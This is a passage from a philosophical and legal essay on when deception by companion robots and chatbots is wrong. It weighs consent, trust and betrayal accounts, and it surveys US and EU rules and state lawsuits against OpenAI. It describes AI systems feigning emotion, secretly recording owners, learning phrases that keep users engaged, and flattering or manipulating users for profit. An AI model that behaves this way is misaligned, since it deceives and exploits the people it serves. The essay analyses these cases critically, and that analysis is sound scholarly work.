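A stronger reply is that the aim is a fact about the robot that the owner is entitled to know. If a friend recommends a restaurant, it matters whether the restaurant paid him, even if the food is as good as he says. An owner who learned that the exploiter wrote the robot's line to sell subscriptions would hear it differently, and she might well refuse to have such a robot in the house. The two makers then differ in what they are hiding. Both should tell owners that the robot can't be sad, since both know that some will think it can, and the exploiter should also tell them what the line is for.

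This reply is consistent with Scanlon's view that permissibility *rarely* depends on an agent's reasons, because it describes a kind of case where those reasons are part of what someone needs to know. But it doesn't justify the restriction to selfish aims, because the owner in version B would also want to know that her carer had written the robot's lines, and why.

The reply also leaves open whether a deceiver who fails still wrongs anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a salesman who threatens to reveal that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him some sales leads. Everyone in the office already knows, and she takes the threat for a bad joke. She gives him the leads because company policy entitles him to them anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether he has wronged her or has only shown what he is like. The same question arises about an owner who laughs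 at the exploiter's line and renews because she enjoys the robot's company. The own-ends claim doesn't apply to her, since she wasn't deceived.

### Trust that a speaker invites

Some philosophers argue that lying is wrong because it abuses the hearer's trust. Paul Faulkner argues that telling someone something invites her to trust the speaker, and that her trust gives her a reason to believe what he says. A lie can be manipulative because it exploits that reason. Alan Strudler argues that lying is distinctively wrong because it breaches trust, which other kinds of deception need not do. Collin O'Neil connects the wrong with gratitude. A hearer who trusts a speaker gives him something valuable, and he repays her badly if he uses her trust to deceive her.

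On these accounts a kind lie is still a breach of trust, so they don't support the own-ends claim either. But they may explain why version A seems worse than version B. Sætra uses Levine and Schweitzer's distinction between trusting someone's goodwill and trusting someone's principles, such as honesty. The owner probably trusts her carer in both ways. In version B the carer breaches her trust in his honesty but does care about her welfare. In version A the maker breaches both kinds of trust if it presented the robot as caring about her.

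Trust accounts are at their best with lies and have less to offer on other deceptions. *Lying, Deception and Kant* (the essay's own example) 

describes a woman hiding in the bushes from a murderer with a shotgun. She props her hat on a stick a yard away so that he will aim at the wrong place. She means to deceive him, but she hasn't told him anything or committed herself to anything, so she has violated no trust. That seems the right verdict on the hat. It is less satisfying for a seller who paints over the rust on a car and says nothing, or a maker who gives its robot a sad face instead of a sad sentence. Strudler can say that such deceptions are wrong for another reason, for instance because they are manipulative, but then trust explains only some of what robots do.

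Sætra holds that deception is a betrayal only where people expect the truth. In some markets, for example, buyers are supposed to know that a seller's opening price is far above the real one, so it doesn't betray them. But on this view, a company with a terrible reputation betrays nobody. It may still cheat the few customers who believe it, and it shouldn't get credit for making the others suspicious.

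How much honesty people owe each other may depend on their relationship. Patricia Greenspan, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary. For example, a rug seller and a husband can say the same misleading thing but wrong the listener in different ways.

### The robot that looks away

Danaher applies a similar idea to robots. Suppose a robot's owner starts to undress, and the robot turns its eyes away. A person who did this would no longer see her, but the robot keeps recording through a camera elsewhere in its body. Danaher argues that hidden state deception like this by a companion robot is often best understood as a betrayal.

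He relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. A market exchange is a thin relation, limited to an agreed purpose, and the parties owe each other little beyond the terms of the contract and basic decency. Family and friends have thick relations, held together by a shared past and a sense of belonging, and they owe each other loyalty. For Margalit, betrayal is whatever "unglues" a thick relation by giving someone good reason to reconsider what it meant. Betrayal typically involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

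Danaher gives two reasons for thinking that people can have thick relations with robots. First, companies market some robots as friends and carers, and he thinks they shouldn't be able to escape the duties of those roles by pointing out that the robot is a machine. Second, a robot that shares someone's days, laughs with her and helps her out can create the glue that Margalit describes, though a robot that makes coffee in a café probably can't. Once a thick relation exists, concealed recording breaks a duty of loyalty, and the company that receives the video is the third party.

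In a thin relation, a greater good might justify deception fairly easily. A government hoping to prevent a terrorist attack would have a better case than a company wanting marketing data. Deception that betrays loyalty is harder to justify, just as most people would hesitate to report their own son for petty vandalism.

Danaher's argument also shifts attention to the interests of the robot's user, because he is most concerned about hidden state deception that goes against them. Suppose the video goes to the owner's daughter, who is worried about falls and wants nothing for herself. The owner may be safer, but she may also feel that she has been living with an informer. Even though her daughter meant well, the owner may still have to rethink what her evenings with the robot were.

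The robot's maker might reply that the robot is loyal to them, though this would fit poorly with marketing it as a companion. Danaher rejects the reply because the robot has built up its relationship with the person it lives with, and the maker is an outsider to that relationship.

Danaher acknowledges the irony that the argument works only if friendship with a robot can be real. Margalit suggests that thick relations are uniquely human. People who think a robot's affection is fake from the start can't say that the camera destroyed a genuine friendship, but they can still object that the company used a fake one to get into the bedroom.

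Sætra thinks Danaher's line between hidden and superficial states is less clear than it looks. A robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and one that holds its chin as if pondering a question conceals that it could answer at once. Sætra concludes that both signals are deceptive and may be betrayals. The chin example is stronger, because Danaher's definition requires the robot to hide something it has, and a lack of empathy isn't a capacity or a state in the ordinary sense. But Sætra's point applies well to version A, where the robot pretends to be sad and so hides a sales function that it does have.

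A less ambitious way to protect owners is through fiduciary duties, the special loyalty that lawyers and trustees owe their clients even when they aren't friends. Danaher suggests that the law could extend these duties to robots or to the companies that control them. He worries that the duties currently cover only a narrow range of professions, and that relying on them would overlook the benefits of real closeness with robots. But they could protect an owner without requiring a court to decide whether she and her robot were friends.

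### Whether a machine can betray anyone

People rely on many things that they don't trust. The philosopher Annette Baier gave the example of Kant's neighbours, who were said to set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. If a robot is like a clock, it can disappoint its owner without betraying her.

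If robots are only the tools of human deceivers, as Sætra holds, then a robot can't betray the owner who trusted it. The company can betray her, but she may never have thought about the company. It could then escape the charge of betrayal simply because she had put her trust in the robot.

Danaher closes the gap by accepting that a robot can be a friend if it consistently behaves like one. But a company can also be answerable for trust it encouraged someone to place in someone or something else. Suppose a charity sends a volunteer to visit a lonely man every week and secretly has her report on his health to an insurer. He has a complaint against the charity even if he trusted only the volunteer and never knew who sent her. A company that sells a robot as a friend has done much the same, and this explanation works whether or not the robot can be loyal to anyone.

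Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, considers manipulation from the victim's side. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello has the same false belief about his wife, and whatever was wrong with how he came by it is still wrong. Klenk proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it, whatever abilities the manipulator has. He adds that Othello could complain even if his wife had been unfaithful, because he would have reached a true belief in a bad way. On this account the owner can object to how her robot influenced her without settling what the robot is, but she has to say what the injustice was, and for that she has to go back to something like consent or trust.

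### A culture of trust

A deception can also affect people who never meet the robot. Sætra argues that modern Western societies depend on people expecting the truth from each other by default, and that deceptive robots could weaken this expectation.

Sætra describes two ways that deception by robots might erode trust. People who discover that a robot has misled them will be slower to trust again, and their suspicion may extend to other people as well as to robots. Over a much longer period, if robots exploit people's responses to eye contact or a friendly voice, those who respond less to such cues will be harder to fool, and evolution could then favour people who are less trusting and less sociable. He thinks this evolutionary change could happen even if nobody noticed the deception.

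He thinks even small lies do some harm. If a man always tells his partner that her clothes look good, she can no longer rely on his opinion of them, although she may trust him as much as ever about everything else.

That example suggests a limit to the worry, because someone who has learned to ignore emails from unknown princes still believes emails from her sister. Whether distrust of robots would spread to people is an empirical question, and Sætra calls for research on it. The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two, since it depends on robots using the same tricks for many generations without anyone regulating them.

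Sætra looks at what happens to the people deceived, so the deceiver's motive doesn't matter directly. It may matter indirectly, because it can affect what people learn when they discover the deception. An owner may feel a little foolish if she finds out that the robot's line was a joke, but she may become suspicious of anything in her home that talks if she finds out that it was a sales technique.

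### The four versions

According to the own-ends claim, only version A can be wrongful deception. None of the accounts based on use, intention or trust limits wrongful deception to version A.

| Account | A: the maker wants renewals | B: the carer wants her to take her pills | C: the software found the line | D: the line was a joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating her merely as a means | Wrong | Wrong if she is competent | Wrong if the company can use her through its software | Not wrong in this way, but perhaps careless |
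| Intention seldom settles permissibility | Depends on the facts; most blame | Depends on the facts; less blame | Same as A if the facts are the same; less blame | Same as A if the facts are the same; least blame |
| Abuse of invited trust | Breach of trust | Breach of trust, despite the goodwill | Breach if the company is answerable for what the robot tells her | No breach if the joke was recognisable |
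| Betrayal of a thick relation | Betrayal if she and the robot are close | A hard case | Betrayal if she and the robot are close | Probably not a betrayal |
| Damage to the culture of trust | Damaging | Damaging | Damaging | Damaging if owners feel misled |

The verdict on Version C depends on how much of the software's behaviour can be attributed to the company. Nobody at the company chose the sentence, but the company chose to let software experiment on its customers. The customers had no chance to refuse, which clearly answers O'Neill's question about consent, even though nobody intended the false belief. Danaher would ask whose purposes the robot serves, and here it serves the company's. To the owner, a robot friend that has learned to say whatever keeps it switched on is no more loyal than one scripted to say it.

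Version D looks worst if the company could easily have found out that owners believed the line. On Scanlon's approach, the company then has the same reasons to remove the line as the maker in version A, however innocent the joke was. If even careful testing would not have revealed that owners believed it, the company has an excuse that the maker lacks.

Version B is hard to judge on Danaher's account because the carer is loyal to the owner's health while deceiving her about the robot. The owner might forgive this if she found out, but she would also have reason to wonder which of the robot's other remarks her carer had written.

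## Judging deception by its effects

Sharkey and Sharkey reject the claim that deception by robots is wrong because the deceiver manipulates people for its own ends. They think the deception should be judged by its likely effects on individuals and society, whether the people behind the robot meant well or badly. For example, a robot's scripted lines can make its owner's life better or worse even if she never learns who wrote them.

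They don't condemn every illusion. A show robot that makes a child want to become an engineer is harmless fun, and they accept that robot pets such as Paro can improve the health of vulnerable people. They worry about robots that seem to understand their surroundings or care about someone but do neither.

Suppose a charity gives lonely people a robot that tells them it loves them. The charity wants nothing in return. Some owners believe the robot, stop going to their lunch club and become lonelier. The charity's deception is wrong on the Sharkeys' account, provided the harm was likely, but not on the own-ends claim.

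They are unclear about whether deception can be wrong without doing harm. In one place they say that it is wrong when it has harmful effects, which allows for other reasons too. Elsewhere they say that its likely effects should determine whether it is wrong, which suggests that nothing else matters. The first, weaker claim is enough to refute the view that deception by robots is wrong because the deceiver manipulates people for its own ends.

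### Attachment to a robot

Some of the harms Sharkey and Sharkey describe come from believing that a robot has feelings, but one of them probably does not. Babies left with a robot for long periods might not form secure attachments to the people who look after them. Nobody could ethically test this, so Sharkey and Sharkey rely on indirect evidence from children in Romanian orphanages, who had little human contact, and from Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers" for company. This is good evidence about neglect, but not about deception. A baby probably has no beliefs about whether a robot loves it, and if anyone is mistaken, it is the parent who thinks the robot is an adequate carer.

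An older child who spends too much time with a robot that always listens and agrees might never learn the give and take of friendship. The Sharkeys admit that such risks are "inevitably speculative".

There is better evidence that people become attached to machines. Researchers have observed attachment to bomb-disposal robots, and toddlers bonded with a robot that spent five months in their day-care centre. But attachment doesn't always depend on deception, as people's affection for robot vacuum cleaners shows. The claim that attachment does harm is also mostly conjecture. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that people with dementia might neglect their friends or grow anxious about the robot, and that families might visit less because they think the robot is providing enough company. In that last case, the family has the false belief, and the person with dementia may get fewer visits even if she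 knows the robot doesn't love her.

Recent experiments with chatbots support the worry that a company could use a trusted machine to steer people for profit. In the 2025 study of companion apps, clingy farewells kept people talking longer, and in the 2026 e-book experiment, a chatbot with a concealed commercial aim sold many readers a sponsored title. But the participants had no long relationship with these chatbots, and both experiments were too short to show whether an artificial companion causes people to lose friends.

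### Overestimating what a robot can do

A robot that seems to understand people may also be given jobs it can't do. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss robot teachers that would have to judge whether a child is misbehaving or ready to learn something new. Many teachers are clear that robots couldn't replace them, but an education authority that is short of staff might be less sure. Similarly, if a child picked up a pair of scissors, a robot minding the child would have to judge whether they were for a craft project or for poking into the toaster.

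These harms depend more directly on a false belief, since someone who knew the robot's limits wouldn't leave it in charge. The scissors example is dated, because current AI models can often tell two such scenes apart in a photograph. But people may find it easier to trust a machine too much when it is usually right. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites an international study from October 2025 in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news contained errors or misrepresented it. This is evidence that the assistants are unreliable, but to show that they harm people through deception, we would also need to know how many people believed the answers and acted on them.

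### What makers should have foreseen

If nobody intended a harmful deception, it is harder to say who is responsible for it. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that the robot is not. Arkin reported that robots had deceived an observer about which route they had taken, but a programmer had written that behaviour by hand. In another experiment, robots evolved misleading signals, but people had designed the evolutionary process and decided what it would reward. By the same reasoning, the company in version C is responsible for the phrase that its software found.

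They are less consistent about users. They doubt that people have much choice about seeing feelings in machines, especially needy ones, yet they conclude that users can share responsibility for wrongful deception. That may be fair to an adult who has read the manual and prefers to ignore it, but it would be harsh on an owner with dementia.

Most of the responsibility falls on makers and sellers, who should have foreseen how people would interpret their products. Sometimes the misunderstanding is clearly foreseeable, as when marketing said a small robot called Cozmo had "real emotions". The joke in version D is harder to judge. If one owner in ten takes it literally, a trial with 30 typical owners has about a 96% chance of including at least one who does, so a company that skipped the trial has little excuse. If only one owner in a thousand takes it literally, the chance is about 3%, and the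 company could have been careful and still missed the problem.

This account therefore judges whether a deception is wrong by its effects, and who is responsible for it by whether it was foreseeable. If an unforeseeable deception does serious harm, it seems to be a wrong nobody committed, which many people would call bad luck. One reply is that calling the deception wrong is still useful, because the company should remove the line even if nobody deserves blame. Another is that the Sharkeys mostly speak of *likely* effects, and an effect nobody could have predicted may not have been likely.

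### Proving safety first

Sharkey and Sharkey would rather prevent harm than assign blame for it. Scheutz suggests that the law should require robots to continually remind people that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt this would stop people from becoming attached, and think it might spoil the comfort a robot pet gives.

One proposal is to treat robots more like medicines. A manufacturer would have to show that its robot doesn't cause psychological harm or infringe anyone's human rights. Robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people would be illegal by default until the maker produced convincing evidence of benefit. A quality mark could show buyers which robots had passed, and the Foundation for Responsible Robotics has piloted one based on eight principles. The law could also stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to sell them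 things.

The comparison with medicines has limits. Some of the harms would take years to appear, and the Sharkeys themselves expect ethics committees to reject the most informative experiments on children. For those uses, a ban until the maker proves safety could easily become permanent. The Sharkeys might welcome that for robot nannies, but keeping a harmless robot seal out of care homes would be a real loss.

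A company can also change a robot's words overnight, whereas a medicine stays the same after its trial. In version C the software keeps trying new phrases, so a certificate would have to cover how it chooses them as well as what it said during testing.

### Objections and replies

Whether a deception harms someone depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a woman would rate her loneliness at 7 out of 10 with no robot, 5 with a robot that falsely says it loves her, and 4 with an equally entertaining robot that doesn't. The false declaration of love leaves her better off than having no robot but worse off than having the honest one. If weekly visits from a volunteer would have brought her loneliness down to 2, even the honest robot looks like a poor choice. Whether the false filter alerts did harm also depends on the comparison.

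Comparing the robot with an honest version of itself shows what the deception does. A council deciding whether to buy robots at all should instead compare them with whatever else the money could pay for. Much of the Sharkeys' concern is that robots will replace human care. That concern bears on the council's decision, and it would apply to honest robots too.

A deception can also wrong someone without making her life measurably worse. A widower whose daughters hire an actor to call him and pose as his son may feel better for the calls and never find out. A defender of the harm account could say that being deceived is itself a harm. But the account would then be hard to apply, because the trials its defenders propose could not detect such a harm. It would also be nearly trivial, since every deception would count as harmful.

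The defender could instead appeal to the effects on society. If people knew that such calls were common, a genuine call from an estranged son would be worth less. This argument applies to widespread practices but not to a single well-kept secret. It seems better to say only that harm is enough to make a deception wrong, and to use the arguments about consent and trust to explain why deceiving the widower is wrong. The requirement that a robot respect human rights, as well as do no psychological harm, already suggests that harm is not the only test.

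Another objection is that failing to foresee a false belief is negligence, not deceit. A builder who forgets to fence off a hole and one who hides it under leaves may both owe damages when somebody falls in, but only the second set a trap. Sharkey and Sharkey can accept this, because they don't have to say that carelessness is as bad as lying.

A defender of the own-ends claim might use the same distinction to argue that *deceit* is wrong only when it is self-serving and that every other wrongful deception is negligence. But the doctor who tells a dying woman that she has a year to live knows that she will believe him and intends her to, so he isn't being negligent.

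### California's law on bots

Legislators have faced a similar choice between motives and effects. California's 2018 bot law, SB 1001, is close to the own-ends claim. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The ban applies only if the person using the bot also means to deceive the other person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

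To break the law, someone must therefore intend to create a false belief and try to steer what another person does. The deceiver doesn't strictly need to gain anything. A volunteer who secretly runs a bot for a candidate she admires could break the law, though people who use bots to sell things usually do so for money.

Even so, the law wouldn't apply to version A, because the owner knows she is talking to a robot and her mistake is about its feelings. Anyone who clearly discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable, even if the bot lies about everything else. The lawyer Schwartz (2019) noted "significant limitations" in the ban and thought it posed little risk to public-service bots.

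The law is still in force. A later bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. It stalled in committee in August 2025.

### The American test for deceptive practices

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. In a policy statement from which two commissioners dissented, the FTC (1983) called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers, acting reasonably, about something "material", meaning something likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead or that the practice misled anyone.

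If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the elderly, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. Misleading a significant minority is enough. The false belief doesn't have to be about money, since the statement quotes a legal commentary on the "sentimental considerations" that ordinary people regard as important. A robot's sadness could be one of them. The FTC would probably have a case in versions A, C and D if enough older owners believed the line and renewed because of it. The carer in version B isn't selling anything, so the test wouldn't apply to her.

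The FTC's standard for consumer injury is much easier to meet than the Sharkeys' standard for harm. The FTC considers people injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, whether or not their preferences were sensible. An owner who would otherwise have cancelled her subscription counts as injured even if she enjoys another year with the robot. The FTC has also acted against encyclopedia salespeople who misled customers about why they were calling, even though the customers learned the truth before they bought anything. A test based on effects can therefore cover some deceptions that leave people no worse off.

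Intent still matters as evidence. If a seller meant to convey a message, the FTC presumes that understanding it that way is reasonable and infers that the message matters to buyers. This helps distinguish the exploiter from the joker, the two companies that sell the same robot with different aims. The joker could argue that no reasonable owner would take the line literally, but the exploiter wanted them to. The FTC (2016) restated its test, and Florida's case against OpenAI relies on a definition with almost the same wording.

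### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers both aims and effects. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to decide differently, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

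The February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include systems that learn to manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require a person with a purpose. A system might pick this up from its training data, or learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. This is very like version C. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and usually for a chatbot that simply gets its facts wrong. A company's defence thus depends largely on what it did about foreseeable risks, much as it would for the Sharkeys.

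The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. If the chatbot pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, and one of them could well have a heart attack, the provider's good intentions are no defence unless the provider took proper precautions. Another example is a companion app that imitates human emotion and makes people so dependent on it that some may become suicidal.

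The requirement of significant harm leaves out many smaller deceptions. The owner in version A loses £120, which may not count as significant unless the line is part of a pattern that makes her dependent on the robot. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are high. But EU consumer law also applies, and there it is enough that a commercial practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision.

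The rules for people who use AI systems leave another gap in Version B. They don't apply to personal, non-professional use, so they could apply to a paid carer but not to a daughter who programs the same sentence. In either case the pills are presumably good for the owner, and the ban would require evidence of significant harm.

### California's law on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, sets a rule for companion chatbots that doesn't depend on intent. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking she was talking to a human, the operator must display a clear notice that she isn't. The law covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet someone's social needs and can keep up a relationship over time, so a talking companion robot would probably qualify.

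When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Every operator must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and must report on it to the state each year from July 2027. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

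The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis for legislators, presents the bill as a response to "emotional manipulation risks". But the bill's notice corrects only the belief that the chatbot is human, so a chatbot can display it and still claim to be sad. The three-hourly reminder resembles the one Scheutz suggested, except that it doesn't mention emotions. The Sharkeys' doubts about his version also apply to this one.

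| Rule | Is intent to mislead necessary? | What else is necessary | Version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2018) | Yes | A false belief about the bot's identity, and the aim of winning a sale or a vote | Not covered, because the owner knows it is a robot |
| FTC policy (1983) | No | A practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | Probably deceptive |
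| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | A distorted decision and likely significant harm | Covered only if the harm is significant |
| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | No | A chatbot that a reasonable person would mistake for a human | No notice necessary, because the owner knows it is a robot |

### The states' cases against OpenAI

Several American states have taken chatbot companies to court. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI over its human-like design and allegedly weak safeguards for minors. This was the first suit by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026.

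Florida's accusations often sound like the own-ends claim. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions in order to earn people's trust and keep them using it. He also alleges that OpenAI knew of the dangers but wanted to win the AI race and make a fortune. If this is true, the case closely resembles version A, with continued use in place of a renewed subscription.

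However, most of the ten counts don't require proof of such a motive. The count for deceptive practices requires only that OpenAI's conduct was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. Others allege negligence or a defective product. To obtain civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida must show that OpenAI acted "willfully", but the statute's definition includes conduct that a company *should have known* was unfair or deceptive.

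The count for fraudulent misrepresentation comes closest to the claim that deception is wrong because the deceiver manipulates people for its own ends. In it, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI designed statements about ChatGPT's safety to get people to subscribe to it or use it. Even in this count, the state says OpenAI knew "or should have known" that the product wasn't safe for teenagers. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as still under deliberation.

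On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young people and will keep adding safeguards.

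These suits also combine accusations about motive with consumer protection laws. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that the states accuse OpenAI of violating their consumer fraud acts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) describes the alleged motive as a "reckless pursuit of profit". The headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes the words "willful" and "reckless". Both words describe a state of mind, but a company is reckless if it ignores a risk, while the own-ends claim requires that it wanted people to believe something false.

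### Why lawmakers avoid intent, and what they lose

Intent is hard to prove, especially inside a company. An employee who writes a sad farewell is unlikely to record that she wants lonely people to believe it, and the person who approved it may have been thinking only about renewal rates. Evidence of effects, such as surveys and sales figures, is easier to obtain. When software has learned a phrase by itself, there may be no intent at all. A company could also avoid a law like SB 1001 by not looking at what its software says. A test based on likely effects also lets authorities act before many people have suffered.

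These reasons mostly concern enforcement. They don't show that motives are morally unimportant, just as setting the same speed limit for everyone doesn't show that speeding to reach a hospital is morally the same as speeding to show off.

A drawback of ignoring intent is that a company that planned to profit from lonely customers may break the same rule as one that made a careless mistake. Penalties can reflect some of the difference. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. Florida's definition of "willful" distinguishes much less between the two companies, because it puts them in the same category.

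People with unusual vulnerabilities can also lose protection. Suppose a company's software detects that an owner with dementia thinks her robot is her late sister, and an employee decides to use this to sell her things. A reasonable person wouldn't make that mistake, so California's companion chatbot law may not require a notice. A rule against intentionally exploiting her false belief would apply even if that belief was unreasonable. The European Commission partly addresses this problem by letting authorities consider the effect on a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised.

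Designers who mean no harm also face more uncertainty. Someone who gives a robot a cheerful voice can know she isn't trying to deceive anyone, but she can't be sure how thousands of strangers will interpret it. If her company could be liable for their mistakes, she has good reason to test the robot on the kind of people who will live with it. She may also leave out a joke that nearly all of them would have enjoyed, in case it misleads the rest.
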